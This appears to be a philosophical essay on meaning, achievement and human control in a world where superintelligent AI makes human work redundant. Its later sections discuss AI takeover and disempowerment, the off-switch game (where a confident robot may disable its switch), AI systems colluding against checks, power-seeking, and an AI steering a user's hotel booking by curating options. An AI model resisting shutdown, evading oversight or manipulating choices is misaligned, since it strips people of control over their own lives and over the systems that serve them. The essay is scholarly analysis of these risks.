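A forecast of 78.6% needn't ruin a match. Chess ratings imply that a player rated 200 points above her opponent will score about 76% on average, and people still play and watch such games. A certain outcome would do more damage, at least for spectators. The lifter would still have to train and lift the weight, because the computer's forecast assumes that she does. If athletes could buy better bodies, a sport could regulate them as motor racing regulates equipment, although Alexander expects endless arguments over what counts as an unfair advantage.

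Chess is the best evidence that a game can survive machines that play it far better. In 2024, twenty-seven years after Deep Blue beat the world champion, Gukesh Dommaraju and Ding Liren played for the title and a prize fund of $2.5 million. A program on an ordinary phone would have beaten either of them, but hardly anybody minded, because the match was meant to find the better human player. Organisers do have to enforce the rule against short cuts by stopping players from consulting such programs.

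People still compete at chess, but machines have taken over much of the exploration, as they have for people who decode old ciphers. A grandmaster who found a new move in a well-known opening used to add to what anyone knew about the game. Now he is more likely to find it with a program before the match, and his rivals can check it the same evening.

*Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020) begins with the Go champion Lee Sedol's retirement in November 2019, three years after he lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo. Lee said that he would not be at the top even if he became number one. Machines made Go pointless for him because he wanted to be the best player, human or machine, but many other professionals kept playing.

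Chess and Go are weak evidence about work that people do for its results. Nobody else needs the result of a chess game, so a better machine takes no customers away from the players. Patients do need the result of surgery, and they would object if a hospital kept a human surgeon for the sake of the activity when a machine was better. Today's chess players also live in a world that still needs human work. They can earn a living from prize money, and most of their fans have jobs. It remains unknown whether people who had *only* games would find them as absorbing.

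### What would be lost

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to produce value. Hammerton explains that, on this theory, a person's orientation towards good things has to bring some value into the world, so caring about them is not enough. Bostrom accepts that people whose effort is entirely redundant would fail this test.

He may be conceding too much. Like the swimmer at the canal, people whose effort is optional can still produce something of value. They fail Metz's test only if it requires value that would not have existed without them. By that strict standard, a surgeon's work today would also lack meaning whenever an equally good colleague was free to do it.

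Bostrom also replies to Metz by suggesting that people could orient themselves to the good just by loving and appreciating it, which a solved world would give them better opportunities to do, and he asks why that shouldn't be enough. Monks and nuns in contemplative orders have long lived by a similar idea. Bostrom develops his version into a theory on which a meaningful life doesn't have to produce anything good. Hammerton objects that Bostrom shows only that one plausible theory allows for meaning in utopia, and doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals. Nor does Bostrom explain how to weigh extra pleasure and beauty against a shortage of meaning, which is necessary to judge whether the exchange is worth it.

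The reply also doesn't resolve the question of purpose. A woman who spends her life listening to Bach with great love may have a meaningful life, but Bach's music doesn't depend on her in any way.

Harry Frankfurt gives a reason to think that this matters even to someone who has everything she wants. In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, an essay from 1992, Frankfurt (2009) thinks the familiar view that a means gets its value from an end outside itself is incomplete. Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, quotes a later statement of his view that useful activity also has value in itself *because* it is useful. On this view, the man with the tomatoes gets food and the pleasure of digging from his garden, and it is also good for him to be doing something useful. He loses that last benefit when a machine can grow the tomatoes for nothing, even if he keeps digging and eating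 them.

Frankfurt thinks people need goals partly so that they have something useful to do. But games can supply goals too. A golfer who badly wants to score under eighty has useful things to do all afternoon, if "useful" means useful for an end he cares about. Moran, in criticizing Frankfurt, similarly notes that people pursue many things for their own sake, including tennis, and that these don't necessarily give a life unity or hold anyone's attention for long. Frankfurt's argument therefore doesn't imply that life in a solved world would be empty, though it does suggest that people who wanted to be useful to others would lose something that games couldn't replace.

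Danaher and Nyholm describe a closely related loss, that of achievement. They judge an achievement by four things:

- how valuable the result is
- how far the person caused it, other than by luck
- what it cost in effort, time or stress
- how freely the person took it on

They argue that automation at work tends to reduce value, causal contribution and the demands on the worker together. Someone who used to make a product and now maintains the machine that makes it is like a musician who has joined the road crew. If a machine takes over the whole job, the worker has no part in the result. In their terms, a person who asked a superintelligence for a cure and received one would look rather like their lottery winner, who bought the ticket but hardly achieved the fortune.

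She could refuse the machine's help and look for the cure herself. But Danaher and Nyholm add that nobody earns more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder, and that finding an easier way can itself be an achievement. A surgeon who operated with one hand tied behind his back would deserve no extra credit. It is therefore hard to recover achievement in practical tasks by refusing to use machines. Games are different because the difficulty is part of what the player is trying to master. Danaher and Nyholm count Sedol's eighteen world titles as achievements even though they think his winning them made the world neither better nor worse.

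They suggest that people look for achievement in hobbies, sport, art and family projects, which people choose more freely than jobs, but admit that machines could open the same gap there. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, finds their thesis ambiguous. It could mean only that automation makes some achievements unavailable, or that it leaves people with fewer opportunities for achievement on balance. The weaker claim is almost certainly true in a solved world. The stronger one depends on how much people would make of their free time, and on whether many amateur achievements, such as playing in a string quartet, can make up for the loss of one like developing a vaccine.

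*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) is more hopeful than Gregory Conti, who fears that AI will destroy the opportunities through which people find a vocation. It suggests instead that AI may inspire ambitious people to greater scientific and artistic achievements. That seems plausible while people can still contribute, but it doesn't address deep redundancy, in which ambitious people would be no more needed than anyone else.

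Evidence about people who stop working suggests what might be lost. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) finds that jobs provide status, purpose and a structure for the day as well as income, and that retirement is causally associated with cognitive decline. Company doesn't seem to be a separate benefit, since when unemployed people see less of others, the main causes appear to be lack of money and loss of standing. Agatonović (2025) goes further and objects that Bostrom overlooks an intrinsic tie between work and the values in human life. The employment evidence doesn't establish such a tie, because it comes from societies in which most working-age adults have jobs, and being without one carries a stigma that might disappear if nobody had one. Fixed rituals could structure the day, and games could confer status. Purpose would be harder to replace, because people can't restore it just by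 keeping busy.

Some people might not miss having a purpose. Bostrom briefly mentions that certain Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and a reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor considers this a stronger point than his main ones. The reviewer adds that people who lived for millions of years should expect their feelings about purpose to change greatly. But someone who now wants to be needed would still lose something she cares about, even if she later stopped caring.

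People who are useful mainly to strangers would lose the most. An engineer who keeps a city's water clean may be shy and childless, but 200,000 people depend on her without knowing her name. In a solved world, the water would stay clean without her work. The purposes that remained would mostly come from being wanted by someone in particular, as a father is at his child's school play or a friend is when there is a speech to give, and she might have very few of those.

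## What control is, and how it differs from being needed

The engineer who keeps a city's water clean controls the supply in an obvious sense, because she opens the valves and sets the chlorine dose. But other people could claim to control it too. The residents want clean water and get it. One councillor cast the deciding vote, seven to six, on whether to add fluoride. The council tells the engineer what standard the water has to meet and can replace her if she misses it. If a machine took over her job, the council could give it the same instructions.

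The word "control" can refer to any of these, and it is easy to slip from one to another without noticing. Four definitions keep them apart:

- Doing the work: the outcome comes about through a person's own effort.
- Success: a person gets the outcome they want, whatever caused it.
- Decisiveness: the outcome would have been different if the person had chosen differently.
- Final say: a person has the recognised and effective ability to set the goals that someone else, or an AI, serves, and to overrule or dismiss it.

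Deep redundancy is a claim only about whether human work is needed. It doesn't settle who gets what they want, whose choices affect the outcome or who is in charge.

The final say has to be both recognised and effective, because it can be either one without the other. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) draws on the sociologist Max Weber's point that a formal right to give orders doesn't guarantee obedience. A king in exile may have an excellent claim to the throne, but no soldier at home follows his orders. A hijacker has no recognised right to command the pilot, who obeys only as long as the hijacker can threaten him.

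### Powerful or lucky

In 1980 the political theorist Brian Barry gave an article the title *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote his definitions. Luck is "the probability of getting what you want without trying", and decisiveness is the amount by which that probability rises if you do try. Added together, they give success:

success = luck + decisiveness

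Suppose a village wants a bypass. There is a 60% chance that the government will build it if nobody campaigns, and a 70% chance if the villagers do. If they campaign, their chance of success is 70%, of which 60 points are luck, because they had that chance anyway, and 10 are decisiveness, the difference their campaign makes. If the bypass is built, they will probably credit the campaign.

Barry reserved the word "power" for a broader idea, how much opposition people can overcome. It therefore depends on what they could do if others wanted something different. If Mexico's interests happen to coincide with those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but that doesn't make it more powerful.

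*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) defines a voter as decisive if she could have changed the result by changing only her own vote. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) describes the same idea as a menu of outcomes. Given how the others vote, a decisive voter's menu has two outcomes, and any other voter's has only one.

Three flatmates, Clara, Dev and Ewa, vote on whether to get a dog, and the majority wins. Each is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. Dev and Ewa can then vote in four equally likely ways:

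| Dev and Ewa's votes | If Clara votes yes | If Clara votes no | Is Clara decisive? | Chance that she gets her way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | Dog | Dog | No | 1/2 |
| Dev yes, Ewa no | Dog | No dog | Yes | 1 |
| Dev no, Ewa yes | Dog | No dog | Yes | 1 |
| Both no | No dog | No dog | No | 1/2 |

Clara is decisive in two of the four cases, so her decisiveness is 1/2. In those two cases she is certain to get her way. In the other two, Dev and Ewa agree with each other and decide the outcome without her, and she has an even chance of agreeing with them. Her success is the average of the last column, which is 3/4.

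The same reasoning works for larger groups and other voting rules. If a voter is decisive with probability *d*, she gets her way every time in that share of cases and half the time in the rest:

success = *d* + (1 − *d*)/2 = 1/2 + *d*/2

*Voting in the European Union* credits this result to Lionel Penrose, who published it in 1946, and notes that even a voter with no influence is on the winning side half the time. If Dev and Ewa secretly threw away Clara's ballots and decided each question by tossing a coin, she would still get her way half the time and might not notice for a while.

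*On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction* (van den Brink and Steffen, 2012) points out that the luck in this formula differs a little from Barry's. Clara tries, since she votes, and she is lucky when she wins and her vote wasn't necessary. Barry was thinking of people who do nothing. The paper's example is a man who lies on a beach wishing he were rich until a seagull drops a diamond into his lap. Van den Brink and Steffen would call him satisfied and reserve "success" for people who attempted something. The broader definition of success, which would include him, is more useful here, because people in a solved world would get a great deal without attempting anything.

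### The king who wants the same things

Suppose a man lives under an absolute king who consults nobody but happens to want exactly what the man wants, including low taxes and peace with the neighbours. The man gets everything he wants from the government, so his success is 1. But the king would have done the same whatever the man had chosen, so the man's decisiveness is 0.

With a decisiveness of 0, the voting formula would give the man a success of only 1/2. It fails here because it assumes that a person who isn't decisive agrees with the outcome no more often than chance, and this man always agrees with it. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004) proves that the formula holds for every voting rule only if all patterns of votes are equally likely. Barry's sum holds without that assumption, so the man's success of 1 is all luck.

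*Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (Kirsch, 2017) includes the extreme case in which everyone always votes alike. If the three flatmates always agreed, each would get their way every time, but none would ever be decisive, because anyone who switched sides would lose two to one.

Partial agreement has a similar effect, in that people who share their neighbours' opinions can be far less decisive yet get their way much more often. Kirsch calculates this for large electorates that decide by simple majority. If a million people vote independently and each is equally likely to vote either way, a voter is decisive about once in 1,250 votes and gets her way 50.04% of the time. If instead a shared mood first makes each proposal popular or unpopular, with every level of support equally likely, she is decisive only once in a million votes but gets her way 75% of the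 time.

A voter can also succeed often by opposing proposals that would fail anyway. *Success versus decisiveness* examines the voting rule that the European Union agreed at Nice in 2000 for a council of 25 member states. If all patterns of votes are equally likely, only 3.6% of proposals pass. When Malta votes against a proposal, it fails 96.7% of the time, because nearly all proposals fail however Malta votes. When Malta votes in favour, the proposal passes only 3.9% of the time. Malta's success over all votes is 50.3%, so by the formula its vote is decisive in well under 1% of cases.

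*Success versus decisiveness* argues that success is nevertheless the better basis for judging a voting rule. It cites Moberg, an observer of the Nice negotiations, who thought that governments wanted to protect their essential interests alongside like-minded countries, whether or not they held the pivotal vote. This seems sensible while the other countries stay like-minded. Lukes and Haglund describe the Taliban as lucky, for a time, that their interests fitted well enough with those of the United States. The king's subject also depends on luck, because he had no say over the holiday and would have none over a war if the king died and his son preferred one.

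A more attentive king might follow the man's wishes as they changed. If the man came to prefer a holiday in August, the king would move it. The man would then be decisive as well as successful, because the outcome would depend on what he wanted. He still wouldn't have the final say, since he could do nothing if the king lost interest in him. An aligned superintelligence would be more like the attentive king than the like-minded one, because it would pursue what people want. People would also have the final say only if they could overrule or dismiss it.

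A king could also produce agreement by changing the man instead of the policy. Lukes and Haglund object to accounts of power that take people's wants as given. Their reasons are that people lower their hopes to fit what seems possible, like the fox who decided that the grapes were sour, and that rulers can shape what people believe through censorship. In Bostrom's plastic utopia, a ruler could have his subjects redesigned to like his decisions. They would then always get what they wanted, but this would be poor evidence that anybody had served them well.

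### The labourer and the owner

A prisoner in a labour camp cuts stone for a new railway. The camp needs him, and the guards would have to replace him if he died. But he gets almost nothing he wants and has no say in where the railway goes. He can affect the work in small ways by slowing down or breaking his tools, at the risk of a beating. This gives him a little leverage over the guards, though it would be odd to call it control.

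Someone can also have control without being needed. Suppose a woman who built up a ferry company retires at seventy and leaves able managers to run it. The ferries would keep running if she died. But she still owns the company, so she can tell the managers to keep an unprofitable route to a small island, sack them if they refuse, or sell the whole fleet.

| | Does the work | Gets what they want | Decisive | Has the final say |
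|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced labourer | Yes | Hardly ever | In small ways, at great risk | No |
| Subject of the like-minded king | No | Always | No | No |
| Subject of the attentive king | No | Always | Yes | No |
| Retired owner | No | Usually | Yes | Yes |

The owner only *usually* gets what she wants, because having the final say does not protect her from storms or a bad year for tourism. In that respect, both of the king's subjects are better off. She also depends on other people to enforce her ownership. If the managers ignored her letter of dismissal, she would need a court to rule in her favour and somebody to change the locks.

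### If the owner never gives an order

Suppose the owner doesn't interfere once in ten years. She may still have the final say, because power is an ability, and van den Brink and Steffen treat it as existing whether or not anyone exercises it. She may even be influencing the company without speaking, if the managers keep the island route because they know she would be furious to lose it.

Political theorists have had much the same argument about business owners as a class. Keith Dowding thinks capitalists enjoy "systematic luck", meaning that society is arranged so that they get much of what they want without acting. Lukes and Haglund reply that this overlooks real power. A government's chances of re-election depend heavily on what investors do, so politicians avoid upsetting them. Investors don't have to do anything beyond their normal business to have this effect.

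Dowding does offer a useful test, which is whether people can respond when someone challenges their interests. Those who are merely lucky can't. The ferry company's owner has had the final say all along if her managers would drop a plan to close the island route when she told them to. If they would go ahead anyway, she has been like the king's subject, perhaps for years, though her dividends would have looked the same in either case.

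So authority doesn't end when it goes unused, but it becomes hard to tell whether it is still there. After ten years the managers may have hired everyone on the staff, and the bank may take instructions only from the finance director. A cautious owner could test her authority by giving a small order now and then. If the managers obey her about the colour of the funnels, that is some evidence that they would obey her about the route, though they might obey her only on minor matters.

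### If the owner no longer understands the business

Her position is weaker if the business has changed beyond her understanding. The company now runs electric ferries, and the managers bring her three proposals for a battery contract, all of which look fine to her. She signs the one they recommend. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to such cases. An AI system that chooses the options and describes the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off the decision.

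*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a stricter standard for approval. The person who approves a recommendation must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks and genuinely override it. By this standard, the owner did not really decide on the battery contract.

The owner might still control the things she cares about. She can want a daily boat to the island, find out whether it comes and sack managers who cancel it, without knowing anything about batteries. Similarly, a patient who couldn't follow the surgeon's explanation can tell whether her knee works afterwards. The owner has the final say over the goals, and she can leave the means to people who understand them.

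For this to work, she has to be able to learn the results from someone other than the managers. A phone call from an islander may be more useful to her than a two-hundred-page annual report. She also needs an auditor for results that stay hidden for years, such as whether the managers have skimped on maintenance. *Behavioural feasible set* mentions a further remedy from economics, in which rival advocates argue against each other so that each exposes what the other left out. But perhaps only another AI could check a superintelligence's work, and it would be little help if the two systems cooperated.

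Nobody who delegates has complete control, so it would be wrong to demand it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes an explanation from American agency law that "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". *The Authority Resolution Framework* argues that an AI agent, by contrast, has no ambition of its own, which makes it a perfect instrument for whoever sets its objective, its permitted actions and the data it relies on. If so, the owner's rival for control is the person who configured the software. But the claim that an agent has no ambition is doubtful for more capable systems. Money and influence help with almost any goal, so a system that pursued its goal effectively might seek them.

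The threat of dismissal also depends on there being a replacement. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) notes that outside vendors, standardised tools and existing infrastructure often constrain how public bodies adopt AI, which reduces their effective control. If only one firm in the world can run electric ferries, the owner can dismiss it, but her boats will stop running. She can still decide whether to have a ferry company, but she no longer has much say over how it runs.

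The owner can therefore keep her authority even if she doesn't use it for a long time and doesn't know much about the business. She loses it when she can no longer find out what her managers are doing with the company, or when she has no tolerable alternative to them. Neither happens just because the company doesn't need her work, although an owner who worked there every day would probably notice the trouble sooner.

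### Three ways of losing power

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three possible forms of human disempowerment by AI: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. He assumes that AI systems seek and acquire a great deal of power without caring whether people flourish, and asks what would follow. He considers the arguments for the most extreme outcomes speculative. His categories are also useful for thinking about a solved world, because we can ask whether redundancy alone would cause each form of disempowerment.

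Bales begins by distinguishing the power to do things from power over others. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more than before, and the patients can do more too. Because one party can gain this kind of power without another losing it, powerful AI does not have to mean powerless people. The inference from "machines do everything" to "people control nothing" has a similar gap, since doing the work is different from being in charge.

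Bales uses "domination" to mean illegitimate power over someone. Having power over people means being able to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't. Such power can be harmless. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players have consented and benefit from it. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, though he suggests it matters whether its holder could use it against people's interests or without regard to them. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, he allows that domination can exist even if the holder never uses the power.

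People don't come under someone's power just because their work is no longer needed. Washing machines made washing by hand unnecessary without giving anyone power over the people who used to do it. A superintelligence that ran the economy and the army might well have power over people, but that power would come from its abilities and from what people had entrusted to it, so it would have the same power even if people were still useful.

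Redundancy might make an AI more or less likely to *use* such power. Bales thinks the case for active domination is most straightforward in a "Goldilocks zone", where AI systems are strong enough to overpower people but still have something to gain from human labour or something to fear from human resistance. A system that did everything better than people would have no use for forced labourers. But Bales adds in a note that if people provide nothing of value to AI, it also has one less reason to avoid harming them.

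Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming social connections and living meaningfully. A woman who lives on her wages can suffer this when a machine takes her job, because she has no other income. A decent pension would repair much of the damage, and in a solved world she would have plenty. Bales's main worry is instead that an AI with very large goals might take the resources that people need to live, which it could do without giving anyone orders.

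The meaningful life is a harder case. If some people, perhaps including the water engineer, can't live meaningfully unless others depend on them, then redundancy does take away part of what Bales lists. But the engineer would lose a purpose rather than control, because she could still chair the council that tells the machines what to do.

Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops. Bales defines it for the species as a whole, so humanity is disenfranchised only if no human process shapes the future, whether a democracy or the whims of a dictator. The definition therefore doesn't fully capture who has control. If one man ruled the world with an army of robots, humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, though billions of people would have no say. Bales recognises that danger separately, as a case in which some humans use AI to disempower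 the rest.

People could be redundant without being disenfranchised if they set civilisation's goals and machines carried them out. Bales mentions that people might leave a plan for AI systems to follow after humanity had died out, and would in a sense still be directing civilisation. In the opposite case, people might keep control of Earth and live well on it while AI systems built a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. They could be as busy as they liked running their own farms, schools and parliaments, but they would have no influence over most of what happened.

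Making human work unnecessary does not by definition remove human control, but it could still lead people to lose it in three ways. First, if machines can achieve any result better than people can, they may also be better at deciding which results to aim for. People might then have little reason to go on choosing, unless there is some value in deferring to them anyway. Second, people who can't run the water supply, or check the machines' reports about it, may have no practical way to dismiss the machines. Third, people could lose their bargaining power. Even the prisoner in the quarry could work slowly, and free workers can strike, but withholding work that nobody needs would put no pressure on anyone.

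## Whether choosing becomes redundant too

A machine that shops for a woman's lamp might still show her three or four and let her pick one. But if it can predict which one she would pick, she needn't do that either, and the argument for deep redundancy extends from effort to choice:

1. A person's choice has an instrumental point only if it gives whoever serves her new information about what she wants.
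2. A superintelligence would already know what she would choose after reflection.
3. So her choosing has no instrumental point.

Losing the need to choose would be more serious than losing chores. The retired ferry owner did no work, but she stayed in charge because she set the company's goals. If a machine can set them for her, it is hard to see what she would still control.

Premise 2 assumes a lot. In *Cass Sunstein on What AI Can and Cannot Do*, a discussion with Rozenshtein, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein says he thinks AI can remove noise and bias from decisions but can't predict revolutions, cultural hits or even a coin flip. One woman's taste in lamps is easier to predict than a revolution. But with larger choices, a person may not yet have a preference to predict. A student torn between medicine and the cello might settle on either after long reflection, depending on whom she talked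 to first. A machine that picked one for her would be making the choice itself, because she would have no settled preference for it to discover.

Even if reflection would lead to a single answer, how sure of it would a machine have to be before it had no reason to ask?

### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing considered keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But a machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a short mathematical paper Russell co-wrote, examines when a machine would leave its off switch alone. It proves results about an idealised robot and does not test a real one.

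A robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person. She knows *U*, but the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot aims only to do what is best for her. It can act at once, which yields *U*; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

If the robot doesn't wait, the best it can do is act when the expected value of *U* is positive and switch itself off otherwise. If it does wait, and she always decides correctly, she lets the good actions through and turns the bad ones into 0. The robot's gain from deferring to her is the difference:

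gain = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The gain is never negative, because her veto removes only losses.

Suppose the robot is deciding whether to cut down an old pear tree that shades her kitchen. If she would prefer the light, *U* is +10, and if she loves the tree, *U* is −10. A robot that is 60% confident she would prefer the light expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 from acting at once. If it asks her first, it expects 0.6 × 10 = 6, because it will cut the tree down only if she prefers the light. At 99% confidence, acting yields 9.8 and asking yields 9.9. The value of her answer falls from 4 to 0.1, and it would be 0 if the robot were certain.

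So far asking has never done any harm, but it can if she sometimes makes mistakes. In the last column below, she gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, whether the action is good or bad.

| Robot's confidence | Acts at once | Asks, and she never errs | Asks, and she errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

The robot should still ask at 60%, but at 99% asking lowers the expected payoff by 0.4. She would catch a real mistake less than once in a hundred times and wrongly stop a good action about five times in a hundred. With these payoffs, and a robot that leans towards acting, asking helps only if she is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The child should not have an off switch, because a toddler could hardly tell whether something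 was wrong with the car's driving.

Their own model of human error assumes that people make more mistakes when less is at stake, rather than erring at a flat rate of 5%. A woman who errs 5% of the time about the tree would err about 43% of the time about something a tenth as important, such as cushions. The robot would therefore stop asking her about cushions once it was 57% confident, but would keep asking about trees until it was 95% confident.

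Designers can't avoid the problem by making the robot less confident than its evidence warrants. Such a robot would defer more often, so it would be easier to correct than an overconfident one. But it would also be less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose between.

The model covers one decision, with one person and a robot that acts only in her interest. It also assumes the robot can learn about *U* only from whether she presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. The argument for redundancy concerns a robot that has other sources, since it has read her letters and watched her make choices for years.

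Later versions relax some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) represents the robot's uncertainty as a random move by nature at the start, and again notes that the robot can't always trust the person to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates a preference, from which the robot estimates what she wants. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even that may not be enough. These models therefore don't show that human choice would stay necessary, because the robot's deference to fallible people depends on uncertainty that a superintelligence might not have.

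### Choice as evidence and choice as authority

Now suppose a neighbour knows for certain that the woman would prefer the light, and cuts the tree down while she is on holiday. She may come home, enjoy the bright kitchen and still be furious with him because it was her tree.

Her choice could matter as evidence of what she wanted, and also because it was hers to make. The off-switch game includes only the first reason. Once somebody knows what she wants, asking her provides no further evidence, so that reason for letting her choose becomes redundant, but her authority over the tree doesn't depend on anybody being ignorant of what she wants.

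Marriage is a clear case of authority. If a perfectly reliable machine predicted that Nadia and Omar would both say yes, and the registrar posted them a certificate, they still wouldn't be married. The philosopher J. L. Austin observed that a person who says "I do" at a wedding is entering into a marriage, not reporting on one. Likewise, predicting that someone would make a promise, resign or give something away doesn't mean she has done it.

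The machine might also predict what Nadia would choose after reflection, which could differ from what she says today. Suppose she turns Omar down, although ten years of careful thought would have led her to accept him. Her refusal is then rather poor evidence of what would be good for her, but it still settles the matter.

Voting combines the two. If a town votes on closing its high street to cars, the result shows the council what residents want, which a very good opinion poll could do just as well. But the vote also decides the question, and a poll has no authority to do that. Suppose Mrs Lind would certainly have voted for closure but was away that day. An official who added a ballot on her behalf would make the count a slightly better record of local opinion, but he would be committing fraud, even if she later confirmed that he had guessed correctly.

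If the town predicted every ballot and nobody cast one, the outcome would still depend on what residents wanted, so they would keep their decisiveness as well as their success. But they could no longer abstain, vote against their own interests out of loyalty to a shopkeeper, or spoil their ballots in protest. The machine could only count them as people who would have done so. They would also have to trust the result, because observers can recount paper ballots but only another equally capable machine could check the forecast. Premise 1 is therefore too narrow even as a claim about results. Choices can be useful because other people can check them, as well as because they reveal what someone wants.

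People don't insist on making every choice themselves. Most would be glad if the right lamp arrived without their choosing it, as long as they could send it back. People also delegate, and *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017) quotes a principle that they should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Conn observes that most of us let Google Maps choose the route, but asks whether we are ready to let a car choose the destination. Someone who tells the car to surprise her is using her authority over where she goes, but a car that picks a restaurant without her permission overrides that authority, even if she would have liked the restaurant.

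In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Susienka defends a human role in some decisions about other people. A prisoner facing a life sentence, or a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for a human life. On this view, a judge could still have a reason to decide cases after machines had become better at it. But an innocent defendant might prefer the more accurate court. She has authority over her own choices, but it isn't clear that anyone else's authority over her is worth preserving if it leads to a wrongful conviction.

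### Machines that hold back

A designer could try to protect people's authority by having the machine treat it as one of the things they want. Russell has argued more generally that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should be uncertain what these are. Those preferences can include a wish to run one's own life. In the last column of the table, asking a fallible owner about her tree leads to a loss of 0.4 when the machine is 99% confident of the answer. If she values deciding for herself at more than that, a machine that aimed only to satisfy her preferences would still ask.

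But other preferences can outweigh this one. If the stakes were a hundred times higher, the loss from asking would be 40, and the machine would go ahead without her unless she valued her say at more than that. Rights don't usually work this way. Nadia keeps her right to refuse Omar even if he is an exceptionally good match. The machine would also be the one estimating how much she valued her say.

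Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the risks of superintelligence, looked for a kind of help that would leave more up to the people it helps. *Free to Optimize* (2009) describes two dangers. Help can be so powerful that people's choices no longer affect what happens to them, and people can rely on it so much that they stop trying, as some heirs to large trust funds do. Yudkowsky rejects the idea that a superintelligence could hide its help to keep people trying, because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

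He illustrates the first danger with an AI whose goal is for someone to have at least $1,000,000. The AI predicts that the person will earn $999,750, so it gives them $250. The person seems to have made 99.975% of the money. But if they were going to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given them the full million. A second AI gives the person a million regardless and leaves them to earn what they can.

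| What he does | AI that tops him up to $1,000,000 | AI that gives him $1,000,000 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Works as usual | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| Does nothing | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

His work makes no difference to what he ends up with under the first AI, but under the second, every dollar he earns adds to his total. So the second AI interfered less with his life, even though it gave him far more money.

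Yudkowsky's suggested solution is a world with better rules and no "meddling gods". People know that gravity makes no exceptions, so they learn to build aeroplanes that fly instead of praying to it to spare them. He compares this with the legal doctrine of precedent, which lets people plan because they know how a court will rule. A superintelligence might, for example, arrange that broken bones always heal within a day and then leave everyone to decide what to climb. One reader replied that the improvements people want may be too complicated to state as simple rules, in which case applying them would take intelligence, and people would again be living under a meddling god. This objection seems right for a rule like "nobody gets cheated", but healing bones looks simple enough to state as a rule.

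In a companion essay, *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky criticises the Culture, the rich and peaceful civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its citizens live for about four hundred years, and superintelligent Minds run its ships and cities and give citizens what they ask for. Yudkowsky compares the citizens to the children in *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, who are supposed to defeat the White Witch, but the lion Aslan does it for them. He thinks beings with human emotions need to make their own destiny, so either superintelligences should stay out of their affairs or the people should have different emotions. He would also let people gradually grow into Minds.

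Udell, in *David Udell's Shortform*, objects to a superintelligence holding back so that people have something worthwhile to do. He argues that it isn't practical benevolence if you had to ask for the danger to be left in place, and that a discovery isn't pioneering if an AI carefully avoided spoiling it. This is a good objection to preserving problems for people to solve, but a much weaker one to leaving them decisions. A father who could choose his grown daughter's career very well leaves the choice to her because it is hers, however easy she finds it, and not because he wants to give her a challenge.

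### Options that an AI has arranged

A superintelligence could leave every choice to people and still decide what they chose. Starting from AI safety, the Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold argue that a powerful AI no more ethical than people would be dangerous, because people treat each other and other animals badly. We should therefore want it to be ethically superhuman. Such an AI might then discourage lapses that people take for granted, such as favouring their own group. Price and Vold accept that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, as when countries banned slavery and child labour. But they worry that the AI might be so good at discouraging bad behaviour that people wouldn't notice the restrictions, and would live in a "well-curated moral zoo".

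An AI can steer a person's choice by deciding which options to show. LessWrong's *2008 Articles Summaries* distinguishes the power to vote for a candidate from the power to choose who runs in an election. Suppose a woman asks an AI for a hotel, and the AI has learned that she nearly always takes the middle price. To get her to stay at the Miramar for $140, it shows her the Miramar with one hotel at $90 and another at $220. To get her to stay at the $90 hotel, it replaces the $220 one with a hostel at $60. In both cases she books the room the AI picked, though nobody forces her.

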